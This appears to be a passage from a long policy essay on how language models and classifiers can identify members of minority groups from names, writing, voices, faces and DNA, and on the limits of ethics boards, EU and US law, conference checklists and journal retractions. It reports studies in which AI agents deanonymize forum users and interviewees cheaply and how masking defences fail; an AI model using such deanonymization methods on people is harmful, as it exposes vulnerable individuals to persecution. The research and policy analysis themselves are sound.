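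The evidence on religion in India is less direct. Dasanaike had the model classify Indian voters and compared the totals with the census. On average, the model's share for each religion was within 0.3 percentage points of the census share. In an earlier version of the study, Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), the Muslim share was 13.9 percent, against 14.2 percent in the census. These totals do not show how often the model was right about a particular voter, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

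A user who does not want to send millions of names to Google can train a small model to imitate Gemini's labels. Dasanaike had Gemini label about 1,200 American names and used these labels to train a very small model that can run on an ordinary computer. Training raised its accuracy from 7 to 76 percent. The method worked less well for Lebanon, where the same small model reached 52 percent on the test names, compared with 75.5 percent for Gemini.

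Withholding a name classifier therefore protects hardly anyone in a group whose distinctive names are often written about. It can still matter for groups whose names are less distinctive. Gemini put only 0.2 percent of Costa Rican voters in the Indigenous category, compared with 2.4 percent in the census, because many Indigenous Costa Ricans have Spanish names. Publishing a classifier trained on good labelled data for such a group would give a hostile user something new. Before deciding, a team can test how well several public models already do the same task.

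A weakness of this comparison is that it measures each release only against what already exists. Name2community was an imperfect substitute for reading names by hand. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's program was faster and could classify every name, and language models then removed the need for labelled data. Each step may have added only a little for a capable user, but together they let one person with a laptop do the work of 200 clerks.

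Language models, however, make old releases of text datasets more dangerous. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even simple classifiers trained on Reddit comments could often guess the writer's gender or country of origin better than chance. The larger danger is that a model with access to web search can work out who the writer is.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. The users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent then searched the web for the person in the summary. It correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost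 between one and four dollars.

Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, and that the main change is the cost. That matters for minorities because few persecutors would pay an investigator to spend hours on every anonymous account in a gay forum. The researchers also point out that people who link an account to their real name are not trying to hide, so the share identified would probably be lower among people who are trying to.

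Lermen and colleagues then tried the agent on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The researchers chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent gave names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine to be right.

Wen and Li (2026) followed in October with a larger test, *AgentDoxx*. They had a language model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. They then removed names and other direct identifiers and asked 15 combinations of models and settings to identify each person. The best five succeeded 47 to 48 percent of the time. For the six strongest combinations with web search, 89 to 97 percent of the high-confidence answers were right, so an attacker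 could easily discard most of the wrong guesses.

The usual defences did not work well. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that the models could already identify. At least one model could still identify 85.3 percent of these interviews. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but it also makes the data less useful for research.

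Participants in real interviews were much harder to identify. In Anthropic's full collection of 1,250 interviews, which also covers other workers and creative professionals, Wen and Li verified only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The true number might be higher, since they had no list of participants to check against. But people with public web pages are easier to find than most. Even so, the same rate would be terrible for a collection of the same size made up of interviews with closeted gay men, because it would expose 43 of them.

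A team that withholds its name classifier but publishes "anonymous" interviews with members of a minority may therefore have its priorities backwards. Anyone can now get a tool that sorts names or searches for the author of a text, but no one outside the team has the interviews until it releases them. The team also has to consider the tools that people will have in five years, which it cannot test.

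### What minorities lose when nobody can count them

Minorities can also benefit from being identifiable in data, so these dangers alone don't justify secrecy. Nobody can show that a bank turns down Black applicants more often than White ones without knowing, or estimating, which applicants are Black. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) explain in *ℓBISG* that American records often leave out race, either because the law prevents its collection or the question is sensitive. Officials who enforce fair-lending laws and researchers who study health or voting therefore have to infer it.

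The standard method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with a Census Bureau table showing which racial groups the bearers of each common surname belong to, and then adjusts for where the person lives. For each group it calculates a weight:

weight = group's share of people with the surname × (group's share of the neighbourhood ÷ group's share of the whole population)

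The probability that the person belongs to a group is that group's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose a country is 80 percent White and 20 percent Black, and 60 percent of people with a certain surname are White and 40 percent Black. In a neighbourhood that is half Black, the White weight is 0.6 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 and the Black weight is 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1. Someone there with this surname has a 73 percent chance of being Black. In a neighbourhood that is 95 percent White, the chance falls to 12 percent.

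BISG often mislabels Black people who live in mostly White areas. In the January version of the study, Dasanaike found that BISG mislabelled about 40 percent of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and more than 65 percent in the richest.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also tested BISG on North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register. They compared it with their own neural network, which uses first and middle names as well as surnames and postal areas. The table shows the results for Black voters, with percentages calculated from the counts in the supplement.

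| | BISG | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All voters in the results | 163,178 | 189,615 |
| Black voters in the results | 33,839 | 39,134 |
| Labelled Black | 21,729 | 42,646 |
| Correctly labelled Black | 15,327 | 28,325 |
| Precision | 71% | 66% |
| Recall | 45% | 72% |

The totals differ because BISG could not classify 14 percent of the voters, and the results exclude those 26,437 people, of whom 5,295 were Black. If those 5,295 count as missed, BISG identified 39 percent of the Black voters, not 45 percent.

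The network overcounts Black voters, although the paper says it removes the bias in counting them. It labelled 9 percent too many people as Black, including 13,256 White voters. Training it on equal numbers from each group probably made it assign too many people to the smaller groups. Its count is still much closer to the true number than that of BISG, which labelled 36 percent too few people as Black even among the voters it could classify.

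Such errors can hide discrimination. Chasalow and colleagues show that if researchers put each person in the most likely group, the gap they measure between two groups will be too small. Suppose that a bank rejects Black applicants 10 percentage points more often than White ones. If 20 percent of the people labelled Black are really White, and 10 percent of those labelled White are really Black, the measured gap will be 10 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 7 points. (This assumes that within each real group, the mislabelled people face the same rejection rate as the others.)

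Researchers can reduce the problem by using the probabilities directly. In Florida, assigning each voter to the most likely race overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

A regulator can do useful work without deciding the race of any one applicant, because errors in guessing race partly cancel out over thousands of people. Someone who wants to attack or arrest members of a group has to decide about individuals. A team therefore has some room to help the regulator more than the persecutor, for example by publishing estimates for large groups and keeping individual scores private.

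All these estimates depend on official statistics, which the US government may soon stop collecting. The Census Bureau posted proposed new rules for the census on September 10, 2026 (Anand, Jarosz and Dick, 2026, *Why Seemingly Arcane Process Changes to the Decennial Census Would be Catastrophic*). The rules would prohibit the census from collecting data on race and ethnicity (KFF, 2026, *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census*). Another proposal would end employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers. These reports cover roughly 50 million people (Grossi, 2026, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*).

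*The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) uses heart disease to show what would be lost without these data. In 2023, heart disease killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans. Health officials can use census figures for the size of each group to calculate that the death rate is 21 percent higher for Black Americans. The death counts alone would make heart disease look like a much bigger problem for White Americans.

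Ending the census question would do little to stop someone from targeting individuals by name, because a language model can sort names without a census table. It would do much more damage to the study of discrimination, because researchers would lose the population figures they need to calculate rates, and BISG would have to rely on increasingly old data. Chasalow and colleagues have developed a version of BISG that replaces the surname table with lists of typical names, which a language model can write. But its main form still needs data on where each group lives, and the form that doesn't use this data needs better lists.

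Census data can also help persecutors. The US Army used maps made from it to help remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and a group that expects persecution may reasonably prefer not to be counted. That is a much stronger reason to restrict small-area tables and protect individual answers than to give up national death rates.

### Queer voices in speech data

The same recordings could help a minority and expose it, which makes it harder to choose what to release. Voice assistants and transcription programs tend to make more mistakes for people who are rare in their training data. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, checked six English speech datasets that developers might use to test for such differences. Between 0 and 1.4 percent of the speakers were labelled as transgender or non-binary. The audit covers only gender identity because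 speech datasets seldom record sexual orientation.

The largest dataset, Common Voice, accepts recordings from anyone with a microphone, but none of its 94,911 speakers are labelled transgender or non-binary. Some may have preferred not to say. Fairspeech was designed to test fairness, but its makers left out non-binary speakers because there were too few. Sheppard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which speech programs did worse for people who gave their gender as "other", but it had only 8 to 86 such speakers per language. They conclude that the six datasets contain too few queer speakers for reliable measurements.

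More recordings would help measure errors for non-binary speakers, but voices are hard to anonymise, and labelled recordings could help someone build a program that guesses gender identity or sexual orientation from speech. A dataset large enough to measure those errors might well be large enough to train such a program.

Sheppard and colleagues also examined two small datasets that researchers made with queer communities. One has recordings of 20 speakers with a range of masculine voices. It was made for voice coaching, but anyone can download it. The other has recordings of 14 speakers who do not identify as simply male or female. Anyone who wants those recordings must first meet the lead researcher and explain how they plan to use them.

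## Do ethics boards and laws cover harm to a group?

The lead researcher voluntarily screens requests for the 14 speakers' recordings. Ethics boards and laws also limit what researchers may release, but they mainly protect the people whose data a study uses and do much less for others whom a tool built from that data could identify.

### How a project passes through an American ethics board

Suppose a team at an American university downloads public posts by people who say they are gay, trains a classifier to guess sexual orientation from writing style, and wants to publish the classifier. The main regulation for such a study is the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991 and revised heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It covers research that those agencies conduct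 or pay for. Many universities apply it to all their research on people, and some states, including Maryland and New York, require this, as Doerr and Meeder (2022) note in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*.

A company that funds its own research generally does not have to follow the rule. For a study published in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether this changed their mood. A Cornell researcher helped analyse the results, and Cornell's institutional review board let him go ahead because Facebook already had the data.

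The university has to decide whether the project is research, meaning work designed to produce knowledge that applies beyond the cases studied. A classifier meant for people outside the training data meets this definition, according to *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary.

It is less clear whether the people who wrote the posts are "human subjects". The current federal regulations, published online in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, define a human subject as a living person with whom the researcher interacts, or about whom the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". The team contacts nobody, so only the second part could apply. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording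 it or that it would not become public. A post that anyone can read is usually not private in this sense, so the university may conclude that the project has no human subjects and needs no review.

A board could object that the definition includes the word "generates". If the classifier correctly labels a named man who has told nobody that he is gay, the team has arguably generated private information about him. SACHRP similarly worries that researchers can now infer so much about people that they are in effect studying "virtual subjects" without following the rules. But this argument covers only people on whom the team itself runs the classifier. If the team tests it on people who have already come out and then publishes it, other people who use it would be the ones generating private information.

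Even if the posts count as private information, the project will probably be exempt. Section 46.104(d)(4)(i) exempts the reuse of identifiable private information that is "publicly available", a phrase the regulation does not define. Another exemption covers researchers who record data without identities, if they do not contact or re-identify anyone. The exemption for public data has none of these conditions, so the team could keep every username.

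Posts from a closed group would be more likely to need review, but SACHRP expects such reviews to be light. A board would probably classify the project as minimal risk, which allows a single reviewer to approve it, and would probably waive the consent requirement.

The reviewer then has to weigh risks against benefits under section 46.111(a)(2). Under that section, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The section gives "the possible effects of the research on public policy" as an example. A reviewer who follows this strictly would check how securely the team stores the posts but ignore what a police force might later do with the program.

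The same section counts the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit. SACHRP criticises this imbalance, because a board may consider a project's value to society but not its dangers to society.

### Does the clause really rule out group harm?

Doerr and Meeder, who work in research ethics, have found that professionals disagree about the clause. Some treat it as absolute. Others think "should not" is weaker than "cannot", so a board may consider group harm to a limited extent. Still others set up boards that can consider long-range effects.

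Doerr and Meeder want the research community to reconsider the clause. They think it conflicts with justice, one of the principles in the 1979 Belmont Report, on which the rule is based. They also argue that group harm has become more likely since then, because removing names from a health dataset leaves people's group characteristics in place, and a finding about a group can quickly become part of software that hospitals use on everyone. They cite a widely used program that predicted patients' needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the program underestimated how ill they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

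The clause's wording gives boards more room than the strict reading allows. It says "should not", whereas the regulation tends to use "may not" for outright prohibitions, as when it stops a single reviewer from rejecting a project without the full board. The clause also concerns the long-range effects of applying knowledge. Someone who downloads a finished classifier and runs it the next morning is using a tool, and the effect is immediate, so a board could reasonably decide that the clause does not cover this. However, SACHRP expected most boards to take the clause as preventing them from protecting groups. Doerr and Meeder say that little is known about what boards actually do, and they call for a survey.

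Deleting the clause would not be enough to bring group harm into the review. The board must decide whether "risks to subjects" are reasonable, and a gay man who never posted anything is not a subject. The regulation does require institutions to report unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but those reports come after the problem has occurred.

However, the clause restricts only the board. Section 46.112 lets other university officials reject a project that the board has approved. A university that wants to consider group harm can therefore do so through a different committee, without a change in the law.

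There are good reasons to limit what boards may consider. Doerr and Meeder think the clause probably came from researchers' fear that boards would block vital work for the sake of the public good. Albert Jonsen, who served on the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, called it "a slippery slope" to let the good of the community justify research, though he was discussing the principle of justice, not this clause.

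Academic freedom is the most serious concern. A board that could reject a study because of its possible effect on policy could suppress any unwelcome finding, including findings that would help a minority. Metcalf and Crawford's *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016) gives the example of a study of racial discrimination in housing that involved interviewing landlords. Sociologists feared in the 1970s that requiring everyone's consent would make such studies impossible. Boards that could consider long-range effects would have many more grounds for refusing a study.

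Too much review can also lead to deaths. Metcalf and Crawford describe a study in which intensive care doctors followed a simple checklist when inserting catheters. The checklist saved 1,500 lives in 18 months, but the researchers faced penalties because they had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner.

Ethics boards may also lack relevant expertise. A board needs only five members, one of them from outside the institution, and they may know nothing about machine learning or policing in other countries. They can invite experts, but the experts cannot vote. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* adds that researchers trying to protect a group may define the wrong one, that new review bodies tend to apply rules inconsistently, and that there is still no strong evidence that complying with existing boards protects participants.

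These objections are much stronger against judging a study's effects on policy than against judging the release of a tool. Nobody can predict how a finding about voting will change the law in ten years, but a board with an invited engineer and someone from the affected group could reasonably estimate who might use a classifier and what it would add to the tools those users already have. A rule that let boards consider foreseeable misuse of whatever the team releases, but not the political consequences of its findings, would address the danger with less risk to academic freedom.

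The US government is considering changes that could lead to less review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plans to revise the Common Rule, and its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* gives "expanding exemptions for certain low-risk research activities" as an example. HHS was still drafting its proposal on September 20, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article that strongly opposes the plan. If officials count the reuse of public data as low risk, boards will probably see even fewer of these projects.

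Another open question is what makes data identifiable. The current rule covers information only if the researcher can "readily" work out who it describes, and agencies are supposed to re-examine this definition at least every four years. SACHRP said in 2022 that this review was overdue, and the Congressional Research Service still listed the definition as an issue in April 2026. Lermen and colleagues found that an AI agent could name two thirds of a set of forum users for a few dollars each, which is hard to reconcile with treating such data as anonymous once the names are removed.

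### Two releases of "public" data

Researchers who reuse social media data often argue that publishing it can do no further harm because it was already public. Two well-known releases tested this argument.

In September 2008, sociologists at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released data from the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students, the entire first-year class at what they called an anonymous university in the northeastern United States. The dataset, *Tastes, Ties, and Time*, included students' home states, degree subjects, political views and friendships, and the researchers had added where each student lived on campus. They had removed names, held back the students' cultural tastes for later release, and required users to apply for access and promise not to identify anyone. Harvard's review board had approved the project and Facebook had given permission, but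 nobody had asked the students.

Michael Zimmer, a scholar of internet ethics, soon identified the university as Harvard College without using the dataset. As he explains in *"But the data is already public"* (2010), he used clues from the researchers' public statements and the codebook, including the size of the class and the distinctive names of Harvard's degree subjects. The codebook also showed that some students were the only ones of their nationality in the class. Anyone who knew such a student could have found their record in the dataset and read the rest of it.

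Jason Kaufman, who led the project, answered that a hacker could get nearly all the same information from Facebook itself. This may not have been true of every profile, because the assistants who downloaded them belonged to Harvard's network on Facebook and could see pages that students had opened only to others at Harvard. The project stopped approving requests for the data in October 2008 and later withdrew it.

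The second release had almost none of these precautions. In May 2016 Emil Kirkegaard, a student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and a co-author posted data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid to the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share their work. The file listed usernames, ages, locations and sexual orientations, along with answers to questions about topics like religion, sex and drugs. Many people use the same username on several sites, so a search engine could link some of these answers to a real name. The accompanying paper defended the release by saying that it "merely presents" public data "in a more useful form".

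Zimmer pointed out that OkCupid let people hide their profiles from anyone who was not logged in, so the file probably included profiles that were never fully public. Aarhus University said that Kirkegaard had not acted on its behalf, and no ethics board had examined the file before its release. The Open Science Framework removed it within days, after OkCupid complained that it infringed copyright, which is meant to protect the company's property.

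The main objection to the file is that it is indeed "a more useful form" of the data. On the website, a hostile user had to look through profiles a few at a time, and OkCupid could have noticed and blocked someone who opened thousands of them. With the file, the same person could list every gay man recorded in a town within seconds.

Metcalf and Crawford argue that the American rules treat risk as depending on what kind of data researchers obtain and how they obtain it, "not what is done with the data after it is obtained". That may once have been reasonable, but researchers can now combine harmless-looking datasets to learn things that no single one contains. One person used New York's published taxi records to guess which drivers were devout Muslims, by looking for drivers who stopped at prayer times. Researchers also tried to confirm the identity of the anonymous artist Banksy by comparing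 the locations of his works with the past addresses of a man a newspaper had named and of the man's wife. They said they had respected the family's privacy because they used only public data.

The diagnosis fits the OkCupid release very well but the Harvard case less well, because a board reviewed the Harvard project and the researchers tried to control what users would do with the data. They failed mainly because they did not realise how easily someone could identify the university. As Kaufman said, "We're sociologists, not technologists". Extending review to public data would not help much if the reviewers also fail to see how easily data can be identified.

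Metcalf and Crawford would like data scientists to agree on enforceable standards of their own, as doctors once did, partly because public trust depends on it. They do not want to apply medical research rules to all data science, and they accept that research which could help a lender discriminate might also help expose the discrimination.

### Reviews that researchers have added

Computer scientists have introduced some standards of this kind at their conferences, where they publish much of their work. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. It replaced this requirement with a checklist in 2021. One question on the checklist is whether the authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as scraped datasets.

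Other conferences have adapted the idea. The *AAAI ICWSM Paper Checklist* (2025), for a conference on social media research, draws on the NeurIPS version and has applied to papers submitted since September 2023. The checklist is mandatory for the 2025 conference, according to ICWSM's instructions, *AAAI Press Proceedings Submission*. In language research, ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* requires authors to fill in a form and discuss the possible effects of their work on society.

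These questions do cover group harm. Birla and Akhtar's *Visibility vs. Engagement* (2025), a study of how two Indian news websites covered LGBTQ people, ends with a checklist, apparently the ICWSM one, that includes questions about "unfair profiling", potential misuse, and steps such as "responsible release" and "access control". The authors answered "Yes" on mitigation and "NA" on negative effects on society, and left the question about misuse blank. Their study used published newspaper articles, so little was at stake, and a conference might have asked them to complete the form. But the example shows how little effort the form can take. A researcher releasing a dangerous classifier could answer every question in a few minutes. At NeurIPS, answering "no" with a reasonable explanation is not in itself grounds for rejection.

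Checklists also come late, because by the time authors submit a paper they have collected the data, trained the model and perhaps posted both online. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) makes this criticism and argues that researchers should think about harm to society before they choose their data and methods.

The Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society, tries to address the problem of timing through advice. In guidelines first issued in 2002 and most recently revised in 2019, it asks researchers to reconsider ethical questions at each stage of a project, including publication. It rejects the idea that public data are automatically fair to use, and holds that researchers owe more protection to more vulnerable people and communities. This advice is closer to what a minority needs than the American exemption for public data,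 but the association cannot stop a release.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has some power because applicants to certain grant programmes receive no money until they complete it. They must write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and say how they will reduce those risks. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement and may ask for changes. By late 2024 the review had been a condition of grants from the university's AI institute for five years, according to Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024).

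Stanford University surveyed and interviewed researchers after the first year of its ethics and society review. According to Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review*, 58 percent felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Harm to minority groups was among the problems the panel raised most often. Michael Bernstein, one of the founders, says in Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

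This evidence is better than the evidence for the conference checklists, but it is still weak. The 58 percent figure is based on about 26 answers, so its margin of error runs from 37 to 77 percent. People who depend on a grant programme may be reluctant to criticise it, and a researcher's feeling that a review influenced the design does not show that the project became safer. A stronger test would compare what researchers proposed to release before the review with what they eventually released, and compare both with similar projects that had no such review.

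### What European law adds

European law gives more protection than the Common Rule because it does not generally exempt public data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 9 prohibits using personal data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and several other traits, unless an exception applies. Gender identity is not on the list, although medical records of a transition would count as health data, which is.

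One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which resembles the OkCupid argument. The EU's highest court has read this exception narrowly. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned at a public event that he was gay. The court ruled in 2024 that this did not entitle Facebook's parent company to use information about his sexual orientation that it had gathered elsewhere.

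The court has also extended Article 9 to inferences. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations, including a partner's name, to be published online. It ruled that the name is sensitive data because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it. A year later it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A researcher who uses a classifier to guess named people's religion or sexuality is therefore probably handling sensitive data, even when the guess is wrong.

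Article 9(2)(j) contains a separate exception for research. It applies only where EU or national law provides for it, so the conditions vary between countries. Under the safeguards required by Article 89, researchers must use no more personal data than they need, and must work with data that do not identify people whenever that is enough for their purpose. A team could often meet these conditions when analysing dating profiles in a secure system, but would find it hard to explain why its research required publishing 70,000 usernames.

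The GDPR also requires an assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and large-scale use of sensitive data normally qualifies. Where appropriate, the organisation must ask the people concerned or their representatives for their views. The assessment comes closest of the legal duties described here to a review of group harm, but it concerns the organisation's own use of the data, and the organisation usually carries it out itself.

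The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some of the tools directly. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has prohibited anyone from selling, supplying or using systems that infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as their face or voice. A dating company that used a program like Wang and Kosinski's on its European customers would break this rule. Companies that do so face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

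The ban has large gaps. Names are not biometric data, so it does not cover Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's classifier of Muslim names, and it probably does not cover a program that works from writing style either. Gender identity is missing here as well. Many minorities have most reason to fear the police, the military and security agencies, but the ban exempts some sorting of biometric data by the police, and the whole Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

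In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed changes to the GDPR, whether data are personal would depend more on who holds them, so a file might count as anonymous for a recipient who could not realistically identify anyone in it. That would make de-identified data easier to share, but the recipient might later gain the means to identify people. The package would also define scientific research more broadly and let more AI developers use sensitive data to detect bias. It would not relax the ban on biometric categorisation.

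### What remains open when a team publishes a model

The American team with the writing-style classifier can probably publish it without ethics approval. The project is exempt from review because it uses public data, and releasing the trained model does not trigger a new review because the model is not information about an identifiable person. The team may later face objections from a journal with its own policy on harm, or from a community that expects a say in how others use its data, as the CARE principles for Indigenous data propose.

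In Europe, the answer depends partly on what someone can extract from the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, advised in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case. A large language model may repeat parts of its training text, whereas a small classifier that stores a few thousand numerical weights will often reveal nothing about any particular person.

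If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict its publication. The law applies again when someone uses the model on real people. This works reasonably well when the user is a European employer, whom a regulator can investigate and fine, but it does nothing about users outside the regulator's reach.

The AI Act leaves a similar gap. It does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to most research before a product reaches the market. The Act does not specify what happens when a university posts a face classifier online for other researchers and anyone can download it. Open-source software gets no exemption from the ban, but "placing on the market" means supplying something in the course of a commercial activity, and a free academic release may not qualify. A European company that downloaded the classifier and used it on customers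 would violate the Act, but a police force outside the EU that used it on people there would not.

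## Should journals refuse or retract research that could harm a group?

A journal's editors can refuse to publish a paper that ethics boards and laws have allowed, or retract it later, which means announcing that readers should no longer rely on it. Anyone who has read the paper still knows the method after a retraction, but the authors lose some of the credit they hoped to gain, and the journal warns other researchers not to build on the work.

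Editors might refuse or retract a paper for three reasons. The people studied may not have given valid consent, or no ethics committee may have approved the study. The science may be bad. Or the study may be sound and properly approved, but likely to help someone hurt a group. Editors can check consent and approval by reading documents, and the science by examining the data and reasoning. Expected harm is much harder to establish because it depends on what strangers will do with the paper.

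Many publishers follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). *Scientific Integrity*, Genomic Press' summary of COPE's position, lists unreliable data, plagiarism and "unethical research" among the grounds for retraction. Expected harm to a group is not on the list, though an editor could argue that research likely to cause it is unethical.

### A program for sorting Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces

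In 2018 a journal owned by the publisher Wiley published a study by Wanquan Liu, then at Curtin University in Australia, and colleagues at Chinese universities. *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, an investigation by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, reports that they photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. The students were all aged 18 to 22 and faced the camera in good light.

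The researchers then looked for the part of the face that best distinguished the groups. An area covering the eyes, nose and mouth worked best, with 78 percent accuracy. Random guessing among three groups of equal size would be right 33 percent of the time. The researchers said little about the purpose of the work, except that it might help anthropologists study how facial features evolve. The program would probably do worse on street camera footage, because the pictures are poorer and most of the people are Han Chinese, and none of the 300 students were.

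In September 2019 four researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper. Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* explains that they objected to how people were likely to use the research, and did not argue that it was wrong or its method poor. Chinese police already had software that alerts them when a camera films someone who looks Uyghur, and IPVM had found Huawei, Hikvision and other companies offering it.

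Those products illustrate the danger, but they also weaken the claim that this paper would add to it. A police force that can buy such software gains little from a study of 300 students. The study may have been more useful for identifying the other two groups, Tibetans and Koreans, because IPVM found no evidence of products that recognise them. China represses Tibetans harshly and deports North Korean refugees.

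Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has campaigned for the paper's retraction since 2019. He told IPVM that computer scientists who call technology neutral and leave the ethics to its users are guilty of "moral disengagement". On this view, a researcher should not help build tools for tracking a persecuted group, even if the police would manage without the help.

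Wiley refused, replying that the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that the field gained from studying people who were not white. The second point would be a good defence of a study that made face recognition more reliable for Uyghurs, for example when unlocking a phone. But this study was about sorting people by ethnicity, and its authors had noted that the facial areas they identified were unsuitable for general face recognition.

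Two years later Curtin University gave Wiley a different reason to retract. In August 2021 it found that Liu had not obtained informed consent from the students or the ethics approvals he needed. The authors had sent Wiley an undated, unsigned consent form that described the research as non-commercial but did not tell the students it would be used to identify particular ethnic groups. They had also sent an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University, dated two months after they submitted the study. Liu declined to answer some of the allegations, resigned and moved to a Chinese university. Curtin also condemned the use of AI to persecute people through ethnic profiling, according to the BBC's *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted*, but the breaches the university found concerned consent and approval.

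Wiley answered in January 2022 with a note under the paper's title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022). Wiley removed Curtin's name from the article and stated that the authors did have approval from Dalian Minzu University. In effect, it accepted the local approval and treated Curtin's complaint as a matter of affiliation.

The journal had meanwhile begun to doubt the data. In September 2020 it issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, which it updated in March 2024. The update, *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), explains that the authors dated the photographs to 2014, but images from the same set seem to appear in a 2010 paper and a 2012 master's thesis. The authors did not resolve the discrepancy. This also weakens the evidence of consent, because an undated consent form is worth even less if nobody knows when the students were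 photographed.

The paper has therefore faced all three kinds of complaint, and it remained published after the 2024 notice. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), another large publisher, did retract a separate study based on the same collection of faces, because the collection had been deleted and the authors would not say whether they had obtained consent.

Many researchers in the field doubt that consent is enough to justify such work. In 2020 *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that about a quarter considered research on vulnerable populations acceptable with consent, while 71 percent said it was or might be unethical. Around 15 percent said nobody should do research into traits such as sexual identity or ethnicity, and over 40 percent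 would require informed consent for it.

The respondents also disagreed about who should act. A slight majority thought peer reviewers' checks on the treatment of human subjects were a good way to prevent ethical breaches. More than 40 percent favoured greater diligence and retractions by journals. Just under half wanted all face-recognition research to require approval by an ethics board, but far fewer were confident that boards could review it well. Two thirds of the respondents worked in Europe or North America, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in China. People who answer a survey on ethics may also care more about ethics than their colleagues do. Anil Jain, a prominent biometrics researcher, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange".

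### DNA papers with police among the authors

Journals have retracted far more papers on DNA than on faces. Forensic geneticists compare short stretches of DNA that vary from person to person. If a suspect's pattern matches a sample from a crime scene, the laboratory needs to know how common the pattern is among people of the same background, because a common one could easily match by chance. Researchers therefore publish how often each variant occurs in each ethnic group. Police can also use these figures to guess the origin of whoever left a sample.

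The authorities in Xinjiang and Tibet have collected DNA from nearly all residents, according to The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities*. In the rest of China, police have concentrated on the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to their sons almost unchanged. By sampling a fraction of the men in an area, police can build family trees that cover many others. A man who freely gives a sample therefore exposes his brothers and cousins to identification without their consent.

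Moreau began looking through the scientific literature after learning in 2016 that Xinjiang was building a DNA database through its passport applications. He found that more than 20 percent of the research on forensic population genetics published in China from 2011 to 2018 focused on Uyghurs, who make up less than 1 percent of the population. He later told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, that relative to population, researchers had studied Uyghurs 30 times and Tibetans 40 times as intensively as the Han majority.

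The second comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Describing a group's genetics takes roughly the same number of samples whether the group has ten million members or a billion, so small groups will always look heavily studied per head. The first comparison is stronger evidence of an imbalance, since China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups and a fifth of the research was on one of them.

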